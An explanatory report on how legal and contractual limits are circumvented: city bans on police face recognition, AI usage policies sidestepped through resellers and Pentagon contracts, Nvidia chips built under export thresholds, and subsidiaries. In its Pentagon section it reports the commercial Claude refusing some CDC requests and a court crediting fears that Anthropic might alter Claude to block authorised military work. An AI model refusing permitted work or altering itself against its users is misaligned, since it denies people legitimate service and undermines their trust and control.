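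The ordinance did not bind private camera owners, so Project NOLA's scanning fell outside it. But officers who acted on the alerts were using face recognition without the examiners, reports or limit to violent crime that the ordinance required. That looks like a breach, though no court has ruled on it.

The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had ordered the automatic alerts switched off in April 2025 until she was sure they complied with the law. The cameras kept running, and after ten men escaped from the city's jail in May, the cameras helped state police find one of the escapees in the French Quarter. Council members then considered an ordinance to authorise live matching, which would permit this workaround.

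### What the verbs cover

San Francisco and Austin both wrote rules that cover more than operating the software, but their officers obtained outside searches anyway. The wording still matters because it determines which of those searches a city can treat as a breach. The Maine Legislature's statute *Facial surveillance* (2021) goes further than either city's rules.

| Rule | Operative words | A search that police request | A match that arrives unasked |
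|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | "obtain, retain, access, or use" | Breach, as the police themselves read it | Lawful if the department logs it |
| Austin | No use of the technology or of "information obtained" from it | Breach if officers use the result, except in an approved emergency | Breach if officers use it |
| Maine | "obtain, retain, possess, access, request or use" | Breach unless it is for a listed purpose and goes through a listed office | Probably a breach, but an exception for evidence may cover it |

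The text of San Francisco's ban is weaker than its reputation suggests. It covers face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", and information obtained from that use. A lawyer could argue that a match made on Daly City's computers was never within the ban, and that the code generally lets departments receive information that outsiders have gathered with surveillance technology. The better reading is that the ban does cover outside results, because the exception for unrequested results would otherwise have little purpose. The police also read it that way in their 2021 bulletin. But the "City-issued" wording still lets the city argue otherwise, which a clearer text would have prevented.

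San Francisco's code also requires the legislators' approval for any agreement, even an oral one, under which an outsider "regularly provides" surveillance data. An occasional favour by email may not count as such an agreement.

Maine deals with both problems by adding the verb "request" and by forbidding agreements for a third party to obtain or use a face-recognition system or its results on the agency's behalf. The law binds state, county and municipal bodies and their employees, so a town could not get round it by asking the county or the fire department.

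The statute deliberately exempts some searches. Police may request one to investigate a serious crime if they have probable cause to believe that the person in the image committed it, or to identify a dead, missing or endangered person. Inside Maine, the request must go to the Bureau of Motor Vehicles. A request to the FBI, or to another state's agency that issues identity documents, must go through the State Police except in an emergency. Emailing an officer in another state to ask for a Clearview search follows neither route, so it would be a plain breach.

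A looser clause in the law does not stop officers from "using evidence that has been generated from a search" if it relates to the investigation of a specific crime. The clause does not specify who must have run the search or require that the request was lawful, so an officer might rely on it to use an unsolicited match from another state's police. A court could reject that reading because the statute makes unlawfully obtained data inadmissible and so wide an exception would defeat the ban. Federal agencies are a separate gap, since the law's definition of a department does not include them.

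Maine's wording closes the request route that Austin and San Francisco police used, and mostly closes the route through unrequested matches, but it is unclear whether Maine officers obey it. The State Police and the Bureau of Motor Vehicles must keep logs of requests, parts of which are public, but a log of approved requests would not show a request made in a private email. Austin's searches came to light through documents that a newspaper obtained.

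The bans differ in their remedies as much as in their wording. In Maine, officials must delete data obtained in breach of the statute, and no court or agency in the state may admit it as evidence. An injured person can sue immediately for a court order, and the officer risks suspension or dismissal. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' 2019 amendment, *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology*, gives the city 30 days to correct an alleged violation before anyone can sue. That works for a missing policy document but works badly for a search that finished years ago, which the city can "correct" only by promising not to do it again. Secure Justice's lawyer said that this should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

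The amendment lets a plaintiff who wins recover legal fees. According to The Voice of San Francisco, three members of the Board proposed repealing that provision in September 2025, and one of them, Matt Dorsey, said it encouraged baseless lawsuits. Without it, a group like Secure Justice would have to pay its own legal fees even if it proved every breach.

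## How do partners, resellers and special contracts undo a developer's ban?

Austin's detectives needed another police force to run the software for them. A customer barred by a developer from using a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, can often run the model itself by buying access from a company that did not write the ban. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sells its models directly and also lets Microsoft sell them through its cloud service, so a customer who signs with Microsoft may not have promised OpenAI anything.

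### Whose terms bind the customer

A usage policy works as a contract term, and a contract ordinarily binds only those who agree to it. Suppose a developer forbids military use of its model and licenses the model to a cloud company. A software firm rents the model from the cloud company and builds it into a planning tool, which an army buys. The army has a contract only with the software firm. If that contract does not forbid planning attacks, the army can use the tool to plan one without breaching it. The developer can complain to the cloud company only if the licence required the cloud company to impose the ban on its customers and make them impose it on theirs, a term lawyers call a flow-down clause.

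Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did get its partner companies to agree to a usage policy written for their Pentagon work. The Pentagon has used a government version of Claude through the partners' platforms since March 2025. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a lawsuit described below, calls the policy a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or see what the military typed into the model, so it would have learned of a breach only if someone told it.

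Limits trained into a model apply wherever the model is used. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A customer who dislikes a built-in limit therefore has to ask for a different model, so the developer at least knows about the request.

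### OpenAI's military ban and Microsoft's terms

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. On its face, this ruled out the Pentagon as a customer. But even then, OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban when a reporter asked about a military intelligence agency's use of ChatGPT, according to The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023).

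Meanwhile Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI, was selling the same models through its Azure cloud. It began offering GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to defence customers in June 2023, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024). In March 2026 Wired, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Pentagon had experimented with Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in 2023, while OpenAI's ban was in force. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* reports that Microsoft confirmed the service became available to the US government in 2023 under Microsoft's own terms. Microsoft would not say when the Pentagon got access, but said the service was not approved for top-secret work until 2025.

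Microsoft had explained its terms in the same way two years earlier. At a Pentagon training seminar in October 2023, a Microsoft employee presented slides suggesting that the military could use DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make training pictures for battle management systems, the software commanders use to follow a fight and direct fire. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) quotes replies from both companies. Microsoft said that nobody had begun to use DALL-E this way, and that its own policies would govern any Pentagon use under a Microsoft contract. OpenAI said that it had played no part in the pitch, had sold the Defense Department nothing, and had no partnership with defence agencies. OpenAI's statements could all be true even if the Pentagon used its models, because Microsoft would be the seller.

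If the 2023 tests took place as Wired's sources described, the Pentagon probably broke no rule, because it had accepted Microsoft's terms and not OpenAI's. Microsoft may not have broken one either, depending on whether its licence from OpenAI required it to pass on the military ban. Neither company's statement addressed this. There is no evidence that the Pentagon chose Azure to get round the ban, and it already bought cloud services from Microsoft, so "workaround" may overstate how deliberate the arrangement was. Still, OpenAI's published policy did not indicate that a partner could supply the same models to customers the policy excluded.

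OpenAI then dropped the ban itself. The new policy still prohibited using the service to harm people, with developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer included the words "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* reported the company's explanation that it wanted broad principles that were easy to remember. A company spokesman later added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the narrower wording left room to support military operations as long as the product was not itself a weapon.

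The Pentagon's later purchases show that a developer's name may rarely appear in the paperwork. In September 2024 US Africa Command, which runs American military operations on the continent, cited OpenAI's tools as one reason for buying less than $15 million of Microsoft's Azure services. OpenAI replied that it had no partnership with the command and referred questions to Microsoft. It had also partnered with Carahsoft, a reseller to government agencies. Fortune (2024) counted 83 active Defense Department contracts for generative AI and found OpenAI named in none of them, though it suspected that some of OpenAI's work might be listed under partners' names. These purchases did not breach the ban, which had already ended, but they make it hard for outsiders to check whether military users follow the remaining rule on weapons.

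### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

A customer with enough bargaining power can have the restriction removed from its own contract, without going through a reseller. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract papers that commit the companies to building prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

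Anthropic had already deliberately exempted the military from some of its public rules. By January 2026 its Pentagon policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The two remaining limits, the company's "red lines", prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human control.

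In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put similar wording in all its contracts for AI services. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported, citing unnamed people briefed on the talks, that Google and xAI had accepted the clause and removed some limits from their models. OpenAI also accepted it, but supplied the ordinary ChatGPT, which could still refuse some requests.

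Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept the two red lines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that AI makes possible surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic expected the military to call it in real time for an exception to a red line. A commander who had to call a company in the middle of an attack would have a fair complaint. But by Michael's own account, the idea came from a meeting in December 2025 at which Anthropic offered to allow exceptions, and the California court found no evidence that the company had sought any control beyond the usage limits.

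Hegseth set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026. About an hour before it expired, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

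Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the rulings conflict. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, though it accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C.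 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

For now the Pentagon can continue removing Claude and bar its contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic has kept its red lines but lost the Pentagon as a customer. SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, reported that the Pentagon gave contracts to several other AI companies on 1 May and none to Anthropic. The terms those companies signed determine whether the military can use their models for purposes that Anthropic's red lines forbid.

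The government's ban on Anthropic has also had gaps. The California ruling cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in about April, while other Pentagon offices had orders to remove the company's products.

### OpenAI's agreement and its amendments

OpenAI says it obtained the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) prints part of its contract with the Defense Department. The contract lets the military use the system "for all lawful purposes" but bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". A source told Axios in *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* that the limits reflect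 existing law and that nobody intended to invent new standards.

The weapons clause therefore forbids only what some other rule already forbids. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires testing, senior review and appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it does not ban the weapons, and the department can rewrite it. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this, because it dates the directive in a sentence about testing but gives no date in the clause on human control.

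OpenAI puts more weight on its technical safeguards. The models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other field equipment, OpenAI keeps control of the filters around them, and its own security-cleared engineers work alongside the military. If these measures work as described, they are stronger than a policy whose compliance the developer cannot monitor. OpenAI also said it was not supplying models with the guardrails off.

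A document released in September 2026 raised doubts about that. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes the document, a version of a contract that defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept obtained it through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, after asking only for final contracts. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says the document was a draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. The Pentagon says the phrase is in no active contract. By either account the Pentagon asked for a model that seldom refuses, but it is unclear whether OpenAI promised one. The government blacked out the text of a section with the same heading in the agreement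 of 27 February.

Critics also objected to the first published wording on surveillance. It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", but SiliconANGLE explained that this did not stop the military from using personal data bought from brokers. On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that bars the military from "intentionally" using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including with commercially acquired data.

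### What "domestic", "intentional" and "surveillance" leave out

The terms "domestic" and "U.S. persons" exclude most of the world's population. American law generally counts citizens and permanent residents as US persons, so the clause does not protect a German in Berlin or, on the usual definition, a foreign student in Boston. Neither company hides this. Amodei said in February that Anthropic supports AI for lawful foreign intelligence, in a statement quoted by the journalist Jack Poulson, who also reported a $3.5 million OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command. Both developers thus deliberately exempted surveillance of foreigners. It is less clear whether the clause protects an American living abroad, because the amendment's first sentence contains the word "domestic" and its second does not.

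"Intentionally" and "deliberate" matter more, because American intelligence agencies collect a great deal about Americans without targeting them. An agency may lawfully target a foreigner overseas and record both sides of the conversation when that person writes to someone in Ohio. EFF points out that the government has for years described such collection as incidental, and therefore not intentional. If an analyst asks the model to summarise everything a foreign target received, the model will read the Ohio messages too, and the Pentagon could reasonably say that it had not intentionally surveilled an American. A later search of the stored messages for the person in Ohio by name is a harder case. That looks deliberate in ordinary English, but the government could argue that the surveillance happened when the messages were collected and that searching its own files is not surveillance. Tech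 Policy Press lists the treatment of such incidental data among the issues that the agreement leaves unresolved.

The published text does not define "surveillance". The amendment helps by adding "tracking" and "monitoring", and its mention of bought data closes the most obvious gap in the first version. But someone who assembles a single profile of a protester from public posts, court records and old location data may not think of it as tracking, because it happens once. Anthropic's worry was precisely that AI could turn lawful collection of public information into something much more powerful. The amendment also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", so the Pentagon could argue that the clause forbids nothing the law allows. A court might well reject that argument, since it would make the rest of the sentence pointless.

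The announced exclusion of the NSA has a different weakness, which is that outsiders cannot confirm it is in the contract. OpenAI says the department "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies would not use the service without a new agreement, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written in a post quoted by The Intercept (2026). That promise is not in either of the two contract sentences OpenAI published, though it may appear elsewhere in the contract, most of which is secret. OpenAI can end the agreement if the Pentagon breaks it, but outsiders have no way to establish a breach.

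### Two cloud contracts with Israel

In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Google has long said that ministries using Nimbus must follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the work is not aimed at sensitive military or intelligence tasks. But in December 2024, The Intercept reported that, according to an Israeli finance ministry summary of the contract, the suppliers' terms had been adjusted for Nimbus and only the adjusted terms applied.

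In October 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported, citing ministry documents, that the two companies may not suspend or restrict Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks their standard terms. Google replied that the terms and policy governing Nimbus had not changed, and it rejected as false any suggestion that it evades its legal obligations. The full contract is not public. If the reports are accurate, Google's published policy still exists, but Google can't cut off the customer for breaking it, and a breach of the policy would not be a breach of the contract.

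Microsoft served the Israeli military under its standard terms. In August 2025 the same three outlets reported that Unit 8200, the military's electronic surveillance unit, was using Azure to store a vast archive of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, much of it in the Netherlands. A review Microsoft announced in May had found no evidence that the defence ministry broke its terms, though the company admitted it could not see everything customers do with its products. After the August reports it opened a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had cut off certain storage and AI services to a unit of the ministry, because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Smith said the reviewers had relied on Microsoft's own business records and had not looked at the customer's content.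 Other work for the Israeli military continued.

By then the unit had apparently moved the archive out of the Netherlands. The Guardian reported that it did so within days of the August article and, citing unnamed intelligence sources, that it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's request for comment. Microsoft enforced its terms by stopping the service, which was as much as it could do alone. If the archive did move to Amazon under the Nimbus contract, the reported terms would prevent Amazon from cutting off the service as Microsoft did.

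### Regional bans and resold accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries where customers may use their services, and neither list includes mainland China. In June 2024 OpenAI warned developers in unsupported countries that it would block their access from 9 July. Microsoft then said that its offer had not changed, so eligible business customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through Azure, on servers outside the mainland. As with the Pentagon in 2023, the customers had contracts with Microsoft, and this access did not require anyone to break a rule.

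Reselling accounts is evasion, because the developer's terms forbid it and the intermediaries rely on false details. They open accounts in permitted countries, hide who is using them, and sell access to people in excluded countries. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers. It said that one reselling network had run more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed this traffic with ordinary customers' requests. These figures come from Anthropic, which campaigns for tighter limits on Chinese AI developers but is also the only party that can see the accounts.

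Anthropic now also excludes companies controlled from unsupported countries, wherever they operate. It can therefore refuse such a company's Singapore subsidiary if the subsidiary gives its real name. This ownership test is less effective against a reseller with thousands of invented customers because, according to Anthropic, these networks replace each banned account with a new one.

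## How were chips redesigned to pass under a legal limit?

Export officials can check a chip more easily than a developer can check a customer's identity, because manufacturers publish each chip's speed. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export AI chips above certain technical limits to China. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, responded by designing chips for China that fell just outside the restriction. This was avoidance rather than evasion, because Nvidia announced the chips, published their specifications and sold them openly.

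### What makes a chip fast

A chip's processing speed is how many calculations it can do each second. Its memory bandwidth is how fast it can read data from the memory beside it, and its link speed is how fast it can exchange data with other chips. The job determines which of these limits how fast the chip can do it.

Training a large model can take thousands of chips. Each chip processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The chips then have to combine their results before any of them can start the next round. Training speed therefore depends on the links between chips as well as the processors, because the processors sit idle when slow links delay the exchange.

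A trained model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads most or all of the weights from memory but does only a little arithmetic with each one. A chip that serves one user therefore spends most of its time reading, so memory bandwidth matters more than processing speed. Processing speed matters again when the chip serves many users at once, because it can then read the weights once and do the arithmetic for every user.

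### October 2022: slower links

Under the first limits, a chip needed a licence only if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. BIS calculated the score by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) describes the link speed as the total over all the chip's inputs and outputs, apart from its connection to ordinary working memory. BIS normally refused these licences.

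Nvidia's A100 needed a licence because it had a processing score of 4,992 and its links to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes per second. Its successor, the H100, also needed one, with more than three times the processing score and links of 900 gigabytes per second. A month after the rule came out, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers, and the H800 followed in 2023. They kept the processing scores of the A100 and H100, but their links ran at only 400 gigabytes per second. Their ordinary connections to the rest of the computer added 64 on the A800 and 128 on the H800, for totals of 464 and 528, both under the limit of 600. Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's test and that customers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit.

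The slower links made no difference to a customer running a model on a single chip. They slowed training, but engineers could recover some of the loss with better software. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and wrote its own low-level code to manage the traffic between them. The Bureau of Industry and Security had already concluded in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that certain chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones.

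### October 2023: total processing performance and performance density

The 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test. (In its reply to one commenter BIS wrote that it had kept the test, but the control text does not contain one.) Without it, the A800 and H800 could no longer escape on their links, and their processing scores put them over the limit. BIS also renamed the score total processing performance (TPP) and defined it more carefully:

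**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, that the chip can theoretically perform. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what a chip does when it trains or runs a model. The 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Data sheets usually include this doubling already, so in practice TPP is the advertised number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length.

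Multiplying by bit length allows a fair comparison of chips that use different numerical precision. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or with 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, the highest score counts.

The rule's second measure was new:

**Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres**

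A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area covers logic dies made with modern non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon.

BIS added a density limit to stop companies from buying many small chips that would together equal one banned chip. If Nvidia cut an H100 design into four equal pieces and sold each as a separate chip, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below 4,800, but the same density as the whole chip, so the density limit would still restrict it. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily called such schemes "chiplet workarounds". However, the density test exempts chips below a minimum TPP, and if the design were cut into ten pieces, each would fall just under that minimum, at about 1,580. Linking ten chips to do the work of one is much harder than linking four.

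For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the 2023 rule created two controlled tiers:

| Tier | Which chips | What an exporter to China had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Get a licence, which BIS normally refused |
| Lower | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notify BIS, which had 25 days to object |
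| Neither | All others | Nothing under this control |

The H100 is in the upper tier, and its TPP and density are both more than three times that tier's limits. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) multiply its advertised speed of 1,978.9 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers by 8 to get a TPP of 15,831. They divide that by its die area of 814 square millimetres to get a density of 19.4. BIS uses the highest speed a manufacturer claims, although Patel and colleagues estimate that the H100 can reach less than three-quarters of it in practice.

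### The H20: 32 points under the line

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a die of the same size but an advertised speed of only 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP was therefore 296 × 8 = 2,368, and its density was 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

The H20 was well below the upper tier's thresholds of 4,800 for TPP and 5.92 for density. Its density fell within the range of the lower tier's first test, but its TPP was 32 points, or 1.3%, below that test's minimum of 2,400. Its TPP was high enough for the lower tier's second test, but its density was about 9% below the minimum of 3.2. Nvidia could therefore sell the H20 to China without a licence or even a notice to BIS.

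Staying under these limits was expensive because the H20 used a very large piece of silicon to deliver 15% of the H100's processing speed. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more would have needed a density below 1.6 to stay out of the lower tier, which takes more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, almost twice the H20's area.

The L2, a smaller chip that Nvidia planned for China, avoided the limits because its TPP of 1,544 was below the 1,600 floor, even though its density of about 5.2 was high enough for the lower tier. Other companies also designed chips to fit the limits. Patel and colleagues reported in January 2025 that manufacturers had legally shipped over a million chips that "skirt the line", including models from AMD and Intel.

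### Why a limit on one measure leaves the others free

The 2023 rule limited chips by processing speed and silicon area, but not by the speed of their memory or of the links between chips. Nvidia gave the H20 links as fast as the H100's, more than twice as fast as the H800's, and faster memory than either. Nvidia's specifications, rounded here, show how the unrestricted features changed from one rule to the next.

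| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | What first restricted sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 | 2022 rule |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 | 2023 rule |
| H100 | 15,831 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | 2022 rule |
| H800 | 15,831 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Letter of April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,831 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | 2023 rule |

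A rough calculation shows the effect on running models. For a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, the chip has to read 70 gigabytes per token, which takes the H20 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 about 21. The arithmetic takes about half a millisecond on the H20 and less than a tenth of one on the H100. With a single user, the H20 therefore generates about 57 tokens a second and the H100 about 48, although the H20 has less than a sixth of the TPP. The H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 simultaneous users, and it is much faster at processing long documents, which takes a lot of arithmetic.

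A job runs only as fast as its slowest step, which differs from job to job, so a cap on processing speed mostly affects jobs limited by processing speed. The designer can then use the remaining budget for memory and links, which customers will pay for. The H20 was also somewhat useful for training, because developers increasingly train models by having them write many answers and reinforcing the good ones. Writing those answers is the same work as running a finished model.

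### The April 2025 licence requirement

The government next restricted the H20 by letter, without changing the published thresholds. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The letter covered both measures that the 2023 rule had not limited. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. AMD also needed a licence for its China model, the MI308.

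The restriction did not last long. In July 2025 the Trump administration said it would grant licences for the H20, and in August it announced that Nvidia would give the government 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

### Were the compliant chips what the rules intended?

Nvidia maintains that it followed the rules, which allowed it to sell weaker chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation of its 2023 rule partly supports this. The bureau wrote that it wanted to restrict trade for security reasons "while not impairing trade for civil applications", and it set up the lower tier so that exporters could sell some chips after giving notice. An agency that publishes a limit surely expects companies to sell products below it. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, told Reuters that Nvidia could and should sell AI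 chips to China, just not the most powerful ones. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued more broadly that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

But nine days before the Reuters interview, Raimondo had warned companies at a defence conference that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off in a way that let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Critics say that each redesigned chip defeated the purpose of the rule it complied with. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's success, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House committee on competition with China asked the White House to consider restricting the H20. A different administration imposed the restriction about sixteen months after Raimondo's warning.

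The critics have the stronger case on the A800 and H800. The 2022 rule was meant to hold back the training of advanced models, and BIS itself concluded a year later that chips the rule still allowed could train them nearly as well as the restricted ones.

The H20 is harder to judge because the answer depends on what the 2023 rule was for. If the aim was still to slow training, the rule achieved a large reduction, though not a ban. It took away most of each chip's processing speed, so a million H20s have the same total TPP as about 150,000 H100s, and Chinese companies would have had to coordinate far more chips to get the same result. If the aim was to limit how much China can use AI, the H20 largely defeated the rule, since the chip ran models about as well as the one it replaced. BIS cited both the development and the deployment of models in its reasons for the rule, which supports either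 reading.

BIS also chose a bright-line rule, which suits chip designers. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily called the 2023 limits "a bright line restriction", and McBarnet found that creative tax lawyers prefer the same kind of rule. But a vaguer test would have left Nvidia unsure which chips it could lawfully sell, and chip designers need to know the limits long before a product is ready.

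### The H200 and the rules in December 2026

The H200, which was not designed for China, has larger and faster memory than the H100 and the same processing speed, so its TPP is more than three times the 2023 limit. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow its sale to China, and the following month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its licensing policy instead of its thresholds. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) replaced the normal refusal with case-by-case review for exports to buyers in China of chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second.

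This time officials based the limits on existing products. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Adding a limit on memory bandwidth closed one of the gaps that Nvidia had used for the H20. Applicants must also report link speed and memory capacity, but the rule does not limit either.

The conditions make it hard to design another chip just for China. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the exporter must explain any change to its specifications since launch. China's total purchases of a model, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what American customers have received of it, so a model sold only in China would have a limit of zero. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment, and the exporter must show that the sales won't delay American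 orders.

Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, describe how sending the chips through the United States for testing also let the government collect a 25% tariff. They cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips that China's factories were expected to make in 2026.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. But in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Beijing had its own reasons for keeping them out. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted by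 Technopolis News, thinks it would rather build demand for Chinese chips than depend on better ones from Nvidia. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under import permits that China granted case by case.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that in the third quarter the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since stopped shipping these products to China.

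Nvidia made that decision itself, and the H200 remains legal to sell to China with a licence in December 2026. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a new rule, which its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents as a way to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no changes to the H200 policy. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed the January limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth, so BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence for them. The January policy covers only buyers located in China or Macau, so a Chinese company that orders H200s for its subsidiary in another country still faces the presumption of refusal.

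## How do subsidiaries obtain what the parent is denied?

A subsidiary is legally a separate person from its parent, with its own contracts and bank accounts, even if the parent holds every share. A seller that may not supply Company A can therefore supply Company A's subsidiary, unless the rule also covers affiliates, meaning companies linked by ownership or control. Many restrictions don't depend on who owns the buyer. The export rules on AI chips do, and only for that reason does a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary need a licence for an H200.

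Rule-writers have used three tests to decide which buyers a restriction covers:

| Test | What the seller has to check | Buyers left outside |
|---|---|---|
| Named entity | Whether the buyer's name is on a list | Any subsidiary with its own legal existence that is not on the list |
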